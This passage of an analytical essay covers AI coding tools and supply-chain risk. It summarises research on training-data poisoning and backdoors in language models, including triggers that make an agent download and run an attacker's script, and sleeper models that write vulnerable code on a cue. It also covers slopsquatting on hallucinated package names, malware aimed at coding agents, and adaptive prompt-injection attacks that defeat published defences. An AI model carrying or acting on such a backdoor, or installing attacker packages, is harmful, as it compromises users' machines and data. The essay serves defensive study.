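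Its first example is a C function that takes an integer n and returns n + 1. Trail of Bits asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate it into Python, and all three wrote the obvious equivalent. On most machines, this type of C integer can't go above 2,147,483,647. If n has that value, C leaves the result undefined, so the program might return a large negative number, crash or do anything else. Python's integers have no upper limit, so the translated function returns 2,147,483,648, a difference none of the models caught.

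I̶n̶ ̶s̶h̶o̶r̶t̶

The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Trail of Bits draws. The Python function returns the same result as the C function wherever C defines one, and where C leaves the result undefined, any result is allowed. A conventional translator from C to Python could therefore produce exactly this function without having a bug. As Trail of Bits also points out, the models couldn't determine whether another part of the program relied on the number wrapping round, but a human translator would be in the same position.

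Its second example is a real mistake. When Vendetect, Trail of Bits' plagiarism detector, crashed for one developer, Claude blamed a recursive function and submitted a pull request (a proposed change) that rewrote it. The rewrite stopped the crash but left the tool's output empty. The actual cause was two files in the developer's project whose names differed only in capitalization, which macOS treats as the same name.

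### What a prompt leaves open

Trail of Bits also objects that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, while a compiler is deterministic. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* disputes that this matters. A compiler that picked registers at random would produce a different file every time, but it would be just as useful because every file would do what the programmer wrote. Switching off the random choice between possible next words makes a model repeatable, but it then makes the same mistakes every time. The post attributes the difference between compilers and models to their input. The 892-page Java specification defines what each construct does, and if a program behaves otherwise, someone can fix the Java tools, but no document defines what a prompt must produce.

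alpaylan, in *LLMs could be, but shouldn't be compilers*, makes a similar argument: a prompt in English is underspecified, and many different programs satisfy it. Suppose the owner of the online shop asks for a page that displays customers' comments. A page that runs code hidden in a comment does display the comments, and so does a safe one. The prompt does not choose between them, and models have often chosen badly in tests of exactly this flaw.

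I think these critics are right about correctness, but determinism still matters for checking. Wheeler's method tests whether two files are identical, so the compiler that chooses registers at random would fail even if it contained no malicious code, unless someone first made its random choices repeatable.

 

People who favor the comparison answer that programmers trust compilers for more practical reasons. *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler* recalls when C++ programmers with a puzzling bug had to consider whether the compiler had caused it, and mentions a Microsoft compiler that mishandled variables declared in loops. Mechanical Orchard's author doubts that common compilers are fully deterministic, and thinks people trust them because they have worked for so long. A colleague of his proposes a similar standard for models. She will stop reading a model's code once she has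 spent five hours reviewing a large amount of it without wanting to remove or greatly change anything.

This is a reasonable standard for accidental mistakes, and models could well meet it. But it doesn't protect against Thompson's attack. His compiler translated every program correctly except `login` and itself, so five hours with its other output would have raised no suspicion.

Tests might supply the contract that a prompt lacks. With `whenwords`, any program that passes the tests counts as correct, whether a person or a model wrote it. Mechanical Orchard accepts this when people it trusts wrote the tests, but worries about model-written tests and cases that no test covers. *Let's talk about LLMs* describes how Cloudflare used models to rebuild Next.js, a framework for web applications. The team carried over the original tests feature by feature, but left out one that checks what happens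 when a security-relevant file lacks a required part. The original developers had built up such tests over years, and the feature looked covered even without this one.

A deliberate back door is harder still to catch this way. Thompson's `login` would pass every test that didn't happen to try his password.

### Training a back door into a model

A language model consists of *weights*, billions of numbers that training adjusts, and has no source code that spells out its behaviour. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous collection of mostly public text. In post-training, the developer uses more carefully chosen examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

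Someone who controls the training can hide a behaviour in the weights. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiment of 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write vulnerable code when the prompt contained a simple cue, such as a particular year. As *Kerkoporta* (2026) recounts, later safety training did not remove the behaviour. Like Thompson, the experimenters had full access to the tool they were corrupting. An outsider would have to publish text and hope that a developer collects it for training.

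In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities measured how much text that would take. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random word fragments. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean data and ran each configuration three times, training 72 models in total.

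The attack worked on models of every size tested when 250 documents were poisoned, but 100 were not enough for it to work reliably on any of them. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), or 0.00016% of that model's training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack.

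The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on an existing model. The trigger made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Whether the attack worked depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on the number of clean ones, even when the clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

A model that produces gibberish is a nuisance, but it does not give an attacker access to anyone's computer. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it right after pretraining. They did not test whether the effect would survive post-training. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further clean training gradually weakened that effect. Anthropic notes that earlier work had found it harder to make a model write vulnerable code than to make it produce gibberish. It also thinks an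 attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training data at all.

A year later, a follow-up by Hu, Hu and colleagues, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), tested a much more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at that company. When the agent encountered such a path, it was meant to download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker could change the script at any time without touching the model again.

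The most effective poisoned documents were written in ordinary prose. One was a note about a software change, which mentioned that a certain path now triggered the download command, as if this were a routine installation step. After all the clean post-training, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. The figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With a trigger made of rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%.

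This shows that such a back door can survive post-training, which the 2025 study left open, but not that 250 documents would be enough. At 0.1%, the poison amounts to 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much as in the earlier study. Hu and colleagues report some successes at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier amount. All three of their models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share.

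Other results from 2026 make it hard to predict what would happen in a much larger model:

| Study | What the poison did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Made an agent run a download command | Larger models were more vulnerable, up to 4 billion parameters |
| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | Made a model favour one named thing over another | Larger models kept less of the effect after post-training, up to 1.3 billion parameters |
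| *PoisonForge* | Biased a model's answers on one type of task | No consistent link with size, from 2 to 32 billion parameters |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Planted a triggered behaviour during fine-tuning | A later round of clean preference training switched it off |

These results need not contradict each other, because the behaviours differ so much. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* planted its back door late, in fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues planted theirs in pretraining and found that the same kind of preference training left it almost unchanged. None of these experiments used the far larger models behind the coding agents of 2026. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same limit to the 250-document result, which makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that it could plant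 a complex data-stealing behaviour in a frontier model.

### Whether anyone could check

Ordinary evaluation is unlikely to reveal this kind of back door. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on general benchmarks (for the largest model, 58.5% against 58.3%) and almost never issued the download command without the trigger. In *PoisonForge*, the poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the originals on three standard benchmarks.

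An audit designed to find poisoned models does better. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) examined 108 models, each poisoned on one type of task, and identified the right task for 53 to 56 of them, depending on the run. It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. When the auditors already knew which task to examine, they caught 45 to 49 of the 53 models in which the poison worked strongly. Detection is harder for a buyer who doesn't know what to look for, and harder still if the poison depends on a secret trigger rather than a type of task.

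Wheeler's method has no direct equivalent for weights. A model's training data, along with the training program and settings, is the closest thing it has to source code. If the data is poisoned, the source is poisoned, and a faithful second training run would reproduce the back door. Double-compiling proves only that a compiler matches its source. A person can then read the compiler's source, but nobody can read 100 billion tokens closely enough to notice a few hundred strange documents, especially if they look like ordinary technical notes.

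Language models also have no equivalent of T. Wheeler can use an unrelated compiler as T because the C language determines what the first compilation must do, but no specification determines what a model should learn from a body of text. A different training program would produce different weights and somewhat different behaviour even if everyone involved were honest, so a mismatch would not prove tampering.

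Repeating the original training exactly could still show that nobody had altered the weights afterwards, much as a reproducible build does for a program. But the developer would have to publish all the data and settings, the hardware would have to perform every calculation in the same order, and somebody would have to pay for the training twice. Users of an open model can at least pin its weights by their hash, but users of a hosted model often can't. Mechanical Orchard, for example, complains that the model it relies on keeps changing without a changelog.

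A developer could instead ask two models for the same function and compare how the results behave. Wheeler discusses an older version of this idea, in which several teams write the same program and the majority answer is used. In an experiment, Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Two models trained on much of the same public text could share mistakes for similar reasons, and their training data could contain the same poisoned documents.

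Thompson's back door existed only in machine code, but a model that plants a flaw in a program writes it in Python or C, where a reviewer has some chance of finding it. Developers who treat the model as a compiler and stop reading its output lose that chance. With a coding agent, reading the finished code is not enough, because the download command in Hu and colleagues' experiment would run during the session and could leave nothing in the project. A sandbox without open internet access would block that command even if nobody discovered the back door.

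## Package names that models invent

Hu and colleagues' back door required poisoned training data, but attackers can also exploit a mistake that models make without any tampering. When a developer asks for code, a language model sometimes names a dependency that doesn't exist. Anyone can register an unused name on npm or PyPI, so an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name and wait for people to install it. Researchers call the mistake *package hallucination* and the attack *slopsquatting*.

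Bar Lanyado showed early on that people would install a package whose name a model had invented. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noted which invented names came up repeatedly. He published a harmless package under one of those names, `huggingface-cli`, and it had 30,000 downloads over the next three months.

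### How a model arrives at a false name

A model writes package names the way it writes everything else, by continuing the text. It doesn't look them up unless the harness gives it a tool for that. This works for popular packages, whose names appear many times in the training text. For an obscure package, the model may have learned what such names look like but not the name itself.

The invented name is often one a sensible person would guess. The security company Aikido gives the real command for Lanyado's example as `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`, which is harder to guess than `huggingface-cli`. In Python, the name a programmer imports can also differ from the name of the package she has to install. For instance, she writes `import yaml` to use a package called PyYAML. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, suggests that models from different companies learn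 the same error from tutorials that use the informal name.

Models also mix up programming languages. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, found that 8.7% of the Python package names their models invented were real packages on npm. Only 0.17% were packages that PyPI had since deleted, though the researchers had expected many more.

Models often repeat the package names they invent. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented Python package and ran each one ten more times, using four models. In 43% of cases the model repeated the name in all ten runs, and in 39% it never did. A name that the model repeats every time is probably its most likely answer to that prompt, so making the model less random doesn't remove it. When the researchers restricted the models to more likely word fragments, the rate of invented names rose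 slightly.

This repetition makes the attack practical. An attacker asks a model many ordinary programming questions, collects the package names in its answers, and checks which ones nobody has registered. He then uploads malware under the names that recur. Until he does, a developer who tries to install one of those packages gets an error message. Neither npm nor PyPI reviews a new user's first upload, and Churilov puts the cost of questioning five models about 40,000 times each at roughly $1,160. The attacker never has to contact the victim.

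### Typosquatting and what a registry can check

Slopsquatting is named after *typosquatting*, in which an attacker registers a likely misspelling of a popular package's name. The security company Endor Labs gives the example of `lodahs` for `lodash`. A registry can look for typosquatting by comparing each new name with those of popular packages. Endor Labs argues that this misses invented names, because they aren't misspellings of anything.

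Spracklen and colleagues measured how closely invented names resemble real ones by counting the characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each into the nearest real name. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two changes of a real package, and 48.6% needed six or more. A filter that flags names close to real ones would therefore miss most of the invented names.

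Churilov's newer results are less clear-cut. He looked for names that all five of his models invented, which are especially useful to an attacker because one upload can reach customers of several AI companies. He found 104, and 54 of them were a single change away from the name of a registered package. A similarity check might therefore catch about half of these names. But it would have to compare each new name with every registered one, now about 857,000 on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm. With so many names taken, many legitimate new packages will also have names one or two characters away from an existing one.

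Registries have other ways to block a name. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and treats some spelling variants as identical. After Churilov sent PyPI an earlier list of names, its security team told him that these rules left 41 of the names open to registration. On npm, an organisation can own a prefix such as `@ember/`, and no outsider can publish under it. A registry could also prompt the models and reserve the names they invent, though it would have to repeat this for each new model.

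Once the attacker uploads the package, it is an ordinary malicious package that the registry can scan and remove. Pinning does little to protect someone installing it for the first time, and the attacker can outlast a dependency cooldown by registering the name early and waiting.

### How often models did this in 2024

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models on Python and JavaScript for a paper they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They took half of their prompts from popular questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For the other half, they had a model write programming tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages. The models generated 576,000 code samples.

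It is hard to tell from code exactly which packages it needs, and only 7% of the answers included an install command. So the researchers also asked each model which packages its code required and which it would recommend for the original task. They compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024. Of the 2.23 million package names, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist, and these included 205,474 distinct names.

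The 19.7% depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of their packages on average, while the 13 open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, and the lowest rate among the open models was 13.63%, for a small version of DeepSeek Coder. Apart from Mixtral, the open models had at most 34 billion parameters, and the researchers ran them in compressed form, as a user with ordinary hardware might.

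The researchers then tried three remedies on two of the open models. In the first, they searched a database of popular packages and added descriptions of up to five relevant ones to the prompt. In the second, they had the model label its own suggestions as real or invented and try again if it labelled them invented. In the third, they trained the model further on earlier answers after removing the invented names.

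| Remedy | Invented packages, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | Invented packages, CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Descriptions of real packages in the prompt | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| The model checks its own answer | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Further training | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three together | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Further training reduced invented package names the most, but it also cut DeepSeek Coder's score on a standard coding test from 51.4% to 25.3%. CodeLlama's score fell by only about three points. Self-checking had almost no effect on CodeLlama because the model tended to label every package valid.

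Spracklen and colleagues rejected the alternative of checking each name against the registry, since the attacker may already have registered it. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) avoids this problem by defining hallucinated packages to include any package first registered after the model's training data ended. The attacker's package therefore still counts as hallucinated after he uploads it. A tool that applied this definition strictly would also reject every legitimate package registered after that date.

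### Whether the rate has fallen

Churilov repeated the test in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named did not exist. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models has disappeared among leading models. The commercial models have barely improved. The lowest rate, Claude Haiku 4.5's 3.63%, is about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's two years earlier.

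These figures are less comparable than they appear. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking the models to list packages, while Churilov took his from install commands and import statements in the code. Import statements are easy to misjudge, and when Churilov checked all the names against the live registries in November 2026, he found that earlier versions of his paper had counted many correct imports as inventions. Correcting this and several smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The old prompts may also have been in the new models' training data, which would make the models look better than they are.

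Small models still invent package names far more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and found an overall package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python. Almost half of the packages that one small Qwen model named did not exist. Adding information about real packages to the prompt cut the overall rate to 11.5%.

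None of these rates is for a coding agent that can search the registry. TrendAI, a security company, found that such searches reduced invented dependencies in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor but didn't eliminate them. A search is most useful before an attacker registers the invented name, because the agent learns that the package doesn't exist and can choose another. Afterward, the search finds the attacker's package and his description of it, so the agent would also have to consider the package's age, publisher and number of users.

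Agents also invent names for things other than packages. In July 2026, researchers described an attack called HalluSquatting, in which an agent guesses the wrong name for a code repository or skill and fetches instructions that an attacker has put under that name. The news site Forkast reports that agents used the predicted name in 85% of repository requests and 100% of skill installs, with tools including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. These figures can't be compared with Churilov's 3.6–5.0%, which is a share of all the packages the models named, but they suggest that internet access hasn't solved the problem. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) showed that an attacker can also encourage invention, using harmless-looking skill text that led three coding agents to install packages.

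Attackers have so far registered few of the names. Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 names his models invented had appeared on a registry within about six months, and at least one package contained malware. He didn't inspect most of the others, and researchers may have registered some of them to keep attackers from using the names. His list of the 104 shared names was accidentally public for most of that time. People registered the published names no more often than the others, although his sample was too small to detect anything but a large increase.

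He also found at least 23 suggested names that had previously belonged to malware. The models still recommended these names, although the registries had removed the malware and npm had put harmless placeholders under 13 of the names. Xygeni, another security company, describes a malicious npm package called `unused-imports`, which models suggest in place of the real `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. It was still being installed after npm had restricted it.

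### react-codeshift

An invented name can also spread without further help from a model. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Aikido researcher Charlie Eriksen, describes how this happened with `react-codeshift`, a package nobody had published. Eriksen was searching GitHub for commands that used `npx`, which downloads an npm package and runs it in one step, and found a command for `react-codeshift` in more than 200 repositories. The name looks like a blend of two real tools for rewriting JavaScript code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

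Eriksen traced every copy to one commit of 17 October 2025, which added 47 model-written skills to a public collection. At least two of them contained instructions for the agent to run `npx react-codeshift`. About 100 of the affected repositories were direct copies of the collection. One user had put the skill into more than 30 of his projects, and someone had translated it into Japanese. By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories.

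Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day, then one to four a day for the next five days. He says automated scanners and mirrors normally account for the first day's downloads of a package like this, and that downloads then stop. He concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skill. That is plausible, but a dozen downloads can't show whether an agent or a person ran the command.

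The model produced the false name once, in October. After that, the name was an ordinary error in a document that people copied without checking, and a better model would not have corrected the copies. Npm's decision to block install scripts would not have helped either, because `npx` is designed to run the package it downloads.

### PromptMink

In the PromptMink campaign, the packages were real and the attackers tried to make them attractive. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) reports the findings of the security company ReversingLabs, which attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. The attackers published packages in two layers. The outer packages offered working functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malware, but their dependencies included a malicious package among many reputable ones.

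This arrangement made it easy for the attackers to replace a package that had been removed. When npm removed the malicious package `@hash-validator/v2` on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code as `@validate-sdk/v2` that day and updated the outer package, `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, to use it. The outer package kept its name and whatever reputation it had built up. Early versions of the malware collected configuration files that might contain passwords or keys. Later versions also gave the attackers remote access to the computer and copied whole projects. ReversingLabs counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months.

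On 28 February 2026, a commit co-authored by Claude Opus brought the malware into `openpaw-graveyard`, an automated cryptocurrency trader. The project used `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, which installed the malicious package and exposed the user's wallets. A month earlier, an agent called Zora had written on Moltbook, a discussion site for agents, that this SDK had a function the agent needed.

Pezo infers from these two cases, and from boasts in the documentation about how well the packages worked, that the attackers were writing for coding agents. But such boasts appeal to human developers too, so the attackers may have been writing for both. Claude took part in the commit, but that doesn't show that it chose the package, since the developer could have asked for it by name.

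Pezo sees little difference in principle between this and tricking a developer into using a malicious package. He thinks the new part is that attackers can test the trick first. An attacker who wants to deceive a particular programmer may get only one attempt, but he can give a model the same task hundreds of times, rewrite the documentation after each failure, and publish the version that works best. Thousands of developers then use that model. A registry lookup would not have protected them, because the package existed and worked as described.

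### The pause before installing

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) argues that developers had some protection because they might notice a misspelled package or an unfamiliar download address before pressing Enter. Package managers don't treat installation as a security decision, so this was often the only check. A coding agent that installs packages by itself removes that check.

Developers probably never caught many bad package names by glancing at a command before running it. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen recalls following the official instructions for MikroORM, a database tool, which told him to run a package called `mikro-orm-esm`. Nobody had registered it, so he got an error. If an attacker had registered it, `npx` would have asked whether to proceed, and Eriksen says he would have typed "y" like everyone else. Someone at Alibaba copied the false `huggingface-cli` command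 into a public project's instructions. Spracklen and colleagues cite more than 1,200 documented attacks over six years that relied on confusing package names, most of them from before coding agents existed.

The pause is particularly weak against invented names. A careful reader can spot the misspelling in `lodahs`, but `react-codeshift` isn't misspelled. She would have to open the package's page and notice that it was new and had hardly any users. An agent could make the same check if its developer or harness required it.

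A developer's check may matter more when the package comes from an unusual place. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, the tested agents almost always installed packages from untrusted registries when a project's setup instructions specified those registries. An experienced developer could well have stopped at the unfamiliar address. With these agents, an attacker who can edit the instructions has little need for a clever package name. Developers can limit installations to registries they have chosen, which restores the check without requiring them to approve every command.

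### What agents choose and what people choose

Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes made by AI agents and people in 2,807 popular GitHub projects. They checked whether each new version had a vulnerability that was already public when the change was proposed. Agents chose such a version in 2.46% of cases and people in 1.64%. A patched version was already available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83% of the people's.

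The larger difference was in repairs. Agents fixed 826 vulnerable dependencies and introduced 924, while people fixed 1,975 and introduced 659. The two groups were probably doing different work. Singla and colleagues did not know whether the tasks were comparable, and their totals average nearly ten dependency changes per human pull request and fewer than two per agent pull request. Some of the human changes may have been routine updates intended to fix vulnerabilities, which would explain much of the gap.

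Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, give a more reassuring picture from the same collection of pull requests. Only 1.3% of the 26,760 they studied added a dependency, and the agents stated a version for 75% of the additions, though this includes ranges such as "1.0 or later" as well as pinned versions. Twist and Zhang found 2,128 additions, whereas Singla and colleagues' percentages imply about 24,000. Singla and colleagues covered more languages, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference, so it remains unclear how often agents add dependencies.

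Agents may choose vulnerable versions because their models were trained on old data. A model trained on data from 2024 can recommend the version of a library that was current then, even if researchers have since found a flaw in it. This would fit Singla and colleagues' finding that the nearest fix required a new major version for 36.8% of the vulnerable versions that agents chose, compared with 12.9% of those that people chose. Moving to a new major version often means changing the program as well.

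Skills show a similar pattern, whoever wrote them. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found 1,555 skills that depended on a version with a known CVE, and in 78.3% of them at least one CVE was already public when the author published the skill. Npm packages usually become vulnerable later, when someone discovers a flaw in a dependency they already use. Pinning makes the skills' problem worse because it keeps the vulnerable version in place. A scanner that checks each proposed version against public advisories would catch the known vulnerabilities in both studies, but it would have found no advisory for `react-codeshift` on the day an attacker registered it.

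## SQL injection, Log4Shell and prompt injection: which flaws can be fixed

An attacker who registers an invented package name has to upload code under it, and the registry can delete that code. In a prompt injection, the attacker only has to write text that a model will read. Programmers have dealt before with software that treated a stranger's text as instructions. Databases offer a complete fix for SQL injection, and the maintainers of the logging library Log4j removed the feature behind Log4Shell. Whether prompt injection can also be fixed depends on what made those fixes possible.

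### A query with a gap in it

Suppose the online shop keeps its orders in a database, which programs query in a language called SQL. To show a customer her orders, the shop's program inserts the email address she typed into a query:

```
"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + typed + "'"
```

If she types `ana@example.com`, the database looks for orders with that address. But suppose a visitor types `x' OR 'a'='a` instead. The database then receives this:

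```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

His first quotation mark ends the address early, so the database reads the rest of his text as part of the query. Since 'a' always equals 'a', every order meets the condition, and he gets the whole table.

The programmer could reject quotation marks, but then she would turn away honest customers called O'Brien, and she would have to think of every other character with a special meaning. A *parameterised query* solves the problem without any filter:

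```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?
```

The program sends the query and the typed address separately. The database works out the structure of the query with a question mark in place of the address, and only then compares the visitor's text with the stored addresses. No customer has the address `x' OR 'a'='a`, so the query returns nothing. The programmer doesn't have to recognise an attack, because nothing typed in that position can change the query's structure.

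The question mark can stand only for a value, so if visitors may choose which column to sort by, the programmer has to limit them to a fixed list.

Jeff Forristal documented the first SQL injection exploit in 1998, and people still find such flaws 27 years later, according to Malwarebytes, a security company. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare in websites, thanks to better defaults. The fix works wherever programmers use it, but they can still forget to.

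### Log4Shell

Log4Shell is the closest case in a library. A Java programmer who logs the username from a failed login thinks of it as data. But Log4j had a feature called message lookup substitution. According to JFrog, another security company, it replaced certain special strings in a logged message with text generated at that moment. One type of lookup used JNDI, a Java interface that can fetch objects from other computers. An attacker could type a lookup into a login form or put one in a web request. When the program logged it, Log4j contacted the attacker's server, and the program ran the code that came back.

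The shop's programmer made no mistake by logging a name, and the lookup feature worked as intended. Its designers had not considered that strangers write much of what ends up in a log.

Alibaba's security team reported the flaw to Apache, the foundation that maintains Log4j, on 24 November 2021, and it became public on 9 December, according to JFrog's *Log4j Log4Shell 0-Day Vulnerability*. SecurityWeek dates the first attacks to 1 December, before there was a patch. The Register's *Apache takes off, nukes insecure feature at the heart of Log4j* (2021) describes the first two fixes, and Apache's notices cover the later ones.

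| Log4j release | What changed | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | Message lookups off by default | Run code in certain configurations |
| 2.16.0 | Message lookups removed, JNDI off by default | Crash a program with a lookup that referred to itself |
| 2.17.0 | Self-referring lookups fixed, JNDI barred from using LDAP, the protocol behind the original attack | Run code, if he could already change Log4j's configuration |
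| 2.17.1 | Remaining JNDI data sources restricted in the same way | |

Apache needed several attempts, but it could remove the behaviour completely because a logging library doesn't need to interpret the text it records. In a repaired version, a lookup in a user's name appears in the log exactly as it was typed.

Replacing the old copies took much longer. In July 2022, the US Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected unpatched copies to remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer", because thousands of other packages contained Log4j and many suppliers had no bill of materials to show where. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, according to iTnews' *Log4j vulnerabilities remain 'endemic', says US DHS*. Still, each department could finish replacing its copies, since a program with the repaired library no longer has the flaw.

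### Why a prompt has no question mark

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both come from joining trusted and untrusted text. David C accepts the resemblance, but in his post of 8 December 2025 he calls the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix.

A database executes the query but only stores or compares the values. David C argues that a language model makes no such distinction, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. The role labels that a harness adds are part of that text.

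Developers try to make up for this by training models to prioritize instructions from the right source, marking which text is data, and detecting injections before the model reads them. David C sees all three as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't make one. He therefore doubts that there will ever be a complete fix, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

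The older idea of the confused deputy comes from a compiler that the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

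Programmers can fix this by having the compiler use the customer's rights for any file the customer names, and its own rights only for the statistics. Hardy favoured *capabilities*, in which the customer hands over the right to write to a particular file, not just its name. The customer cannot hand over a right to the billing file because he doesn't have one.

Both fixes require the compiler to identify the source of each request, which it can do because the customer's file name arrives separately from the compiler's own settings. A coding agent's harness can't do the same for the model's commands. When the model outputs a command to delete a file, the command looks the same whether the user's request or a sentence in a bug report led to it. The harness can identify the texts in the context, but not which of them produced the command.

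This explains why current models are easy to confuse, but it doesn't prove that they have to stay that way. Computer memory also holds instructions and data as the same kind of numbers, and David C himself mentions an ARM processor feature that tags memory by purpose and enforces the separation. The processor applies the rule whatever the memory contains, whereas a model trained to respect a label will usually, but not always, do so. Researchers can measure how often it fails.

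### What happens when attackers adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its own rules. Many researchers had tested such defences with a fixed set of known attacks, or with automated methods that weren't tailored to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence and used a lot of computing power. It also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

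The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for the majority. Two of the defences try to keep the model's attention on the user's request. The fixed attacks succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, but the adapted ones succeeded more than 95% of the time. The earlier tests had mainly shown that the defences stopped attacks their designers already knew about.

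The team chose not to measure how hard each defence was to break, and real attackers may have less time and money. David C points out that an attacker will probably have to refine his attempts, so a company that logs failed tool calls may notice him early. Logging works less well for widely sold coding agents, because an attacker can practise on his own copy, as the PromptMink attackers could have done.

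Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, objects to relying on detection for a similar reason. He argues that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. A detector that stops most attempts still reduces harm, which is why companies use imperfect spam filters. But unlike a parameterised query, it can't make the attacker's choice of words irrelevant.

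### CaMeL puts the boundary outside the model

All 12 defences were meant to make a model, or a filter in front of it, handle hostile text better. A stronger reply to David C is to accept that the model can be confused and use ordinary software to control what its output can do. He recommends this himself, and his post links to the CaMeL design, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025.

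CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 *Dual LLM* design. In that design, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. It stores its answer under a label such as "summary 1". The privileged model doesn't read the answer, but it can ask the software to display summary 1.

Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks her assistant to send Bob a document and says his address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address. If someone has planted instructions in the notes, that model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there even though it never read the planted instructions.

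Willison explains how CaMeL handles such a request:

1. The privileged model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which might get the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. Where a step needs someone to read text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which must return a value of a set type, such as an email address.
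3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it carries the notes' tag, and so does anything the program computes from it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a security policy. If the policy allows documents to go only to known addresses and this one is unknown, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

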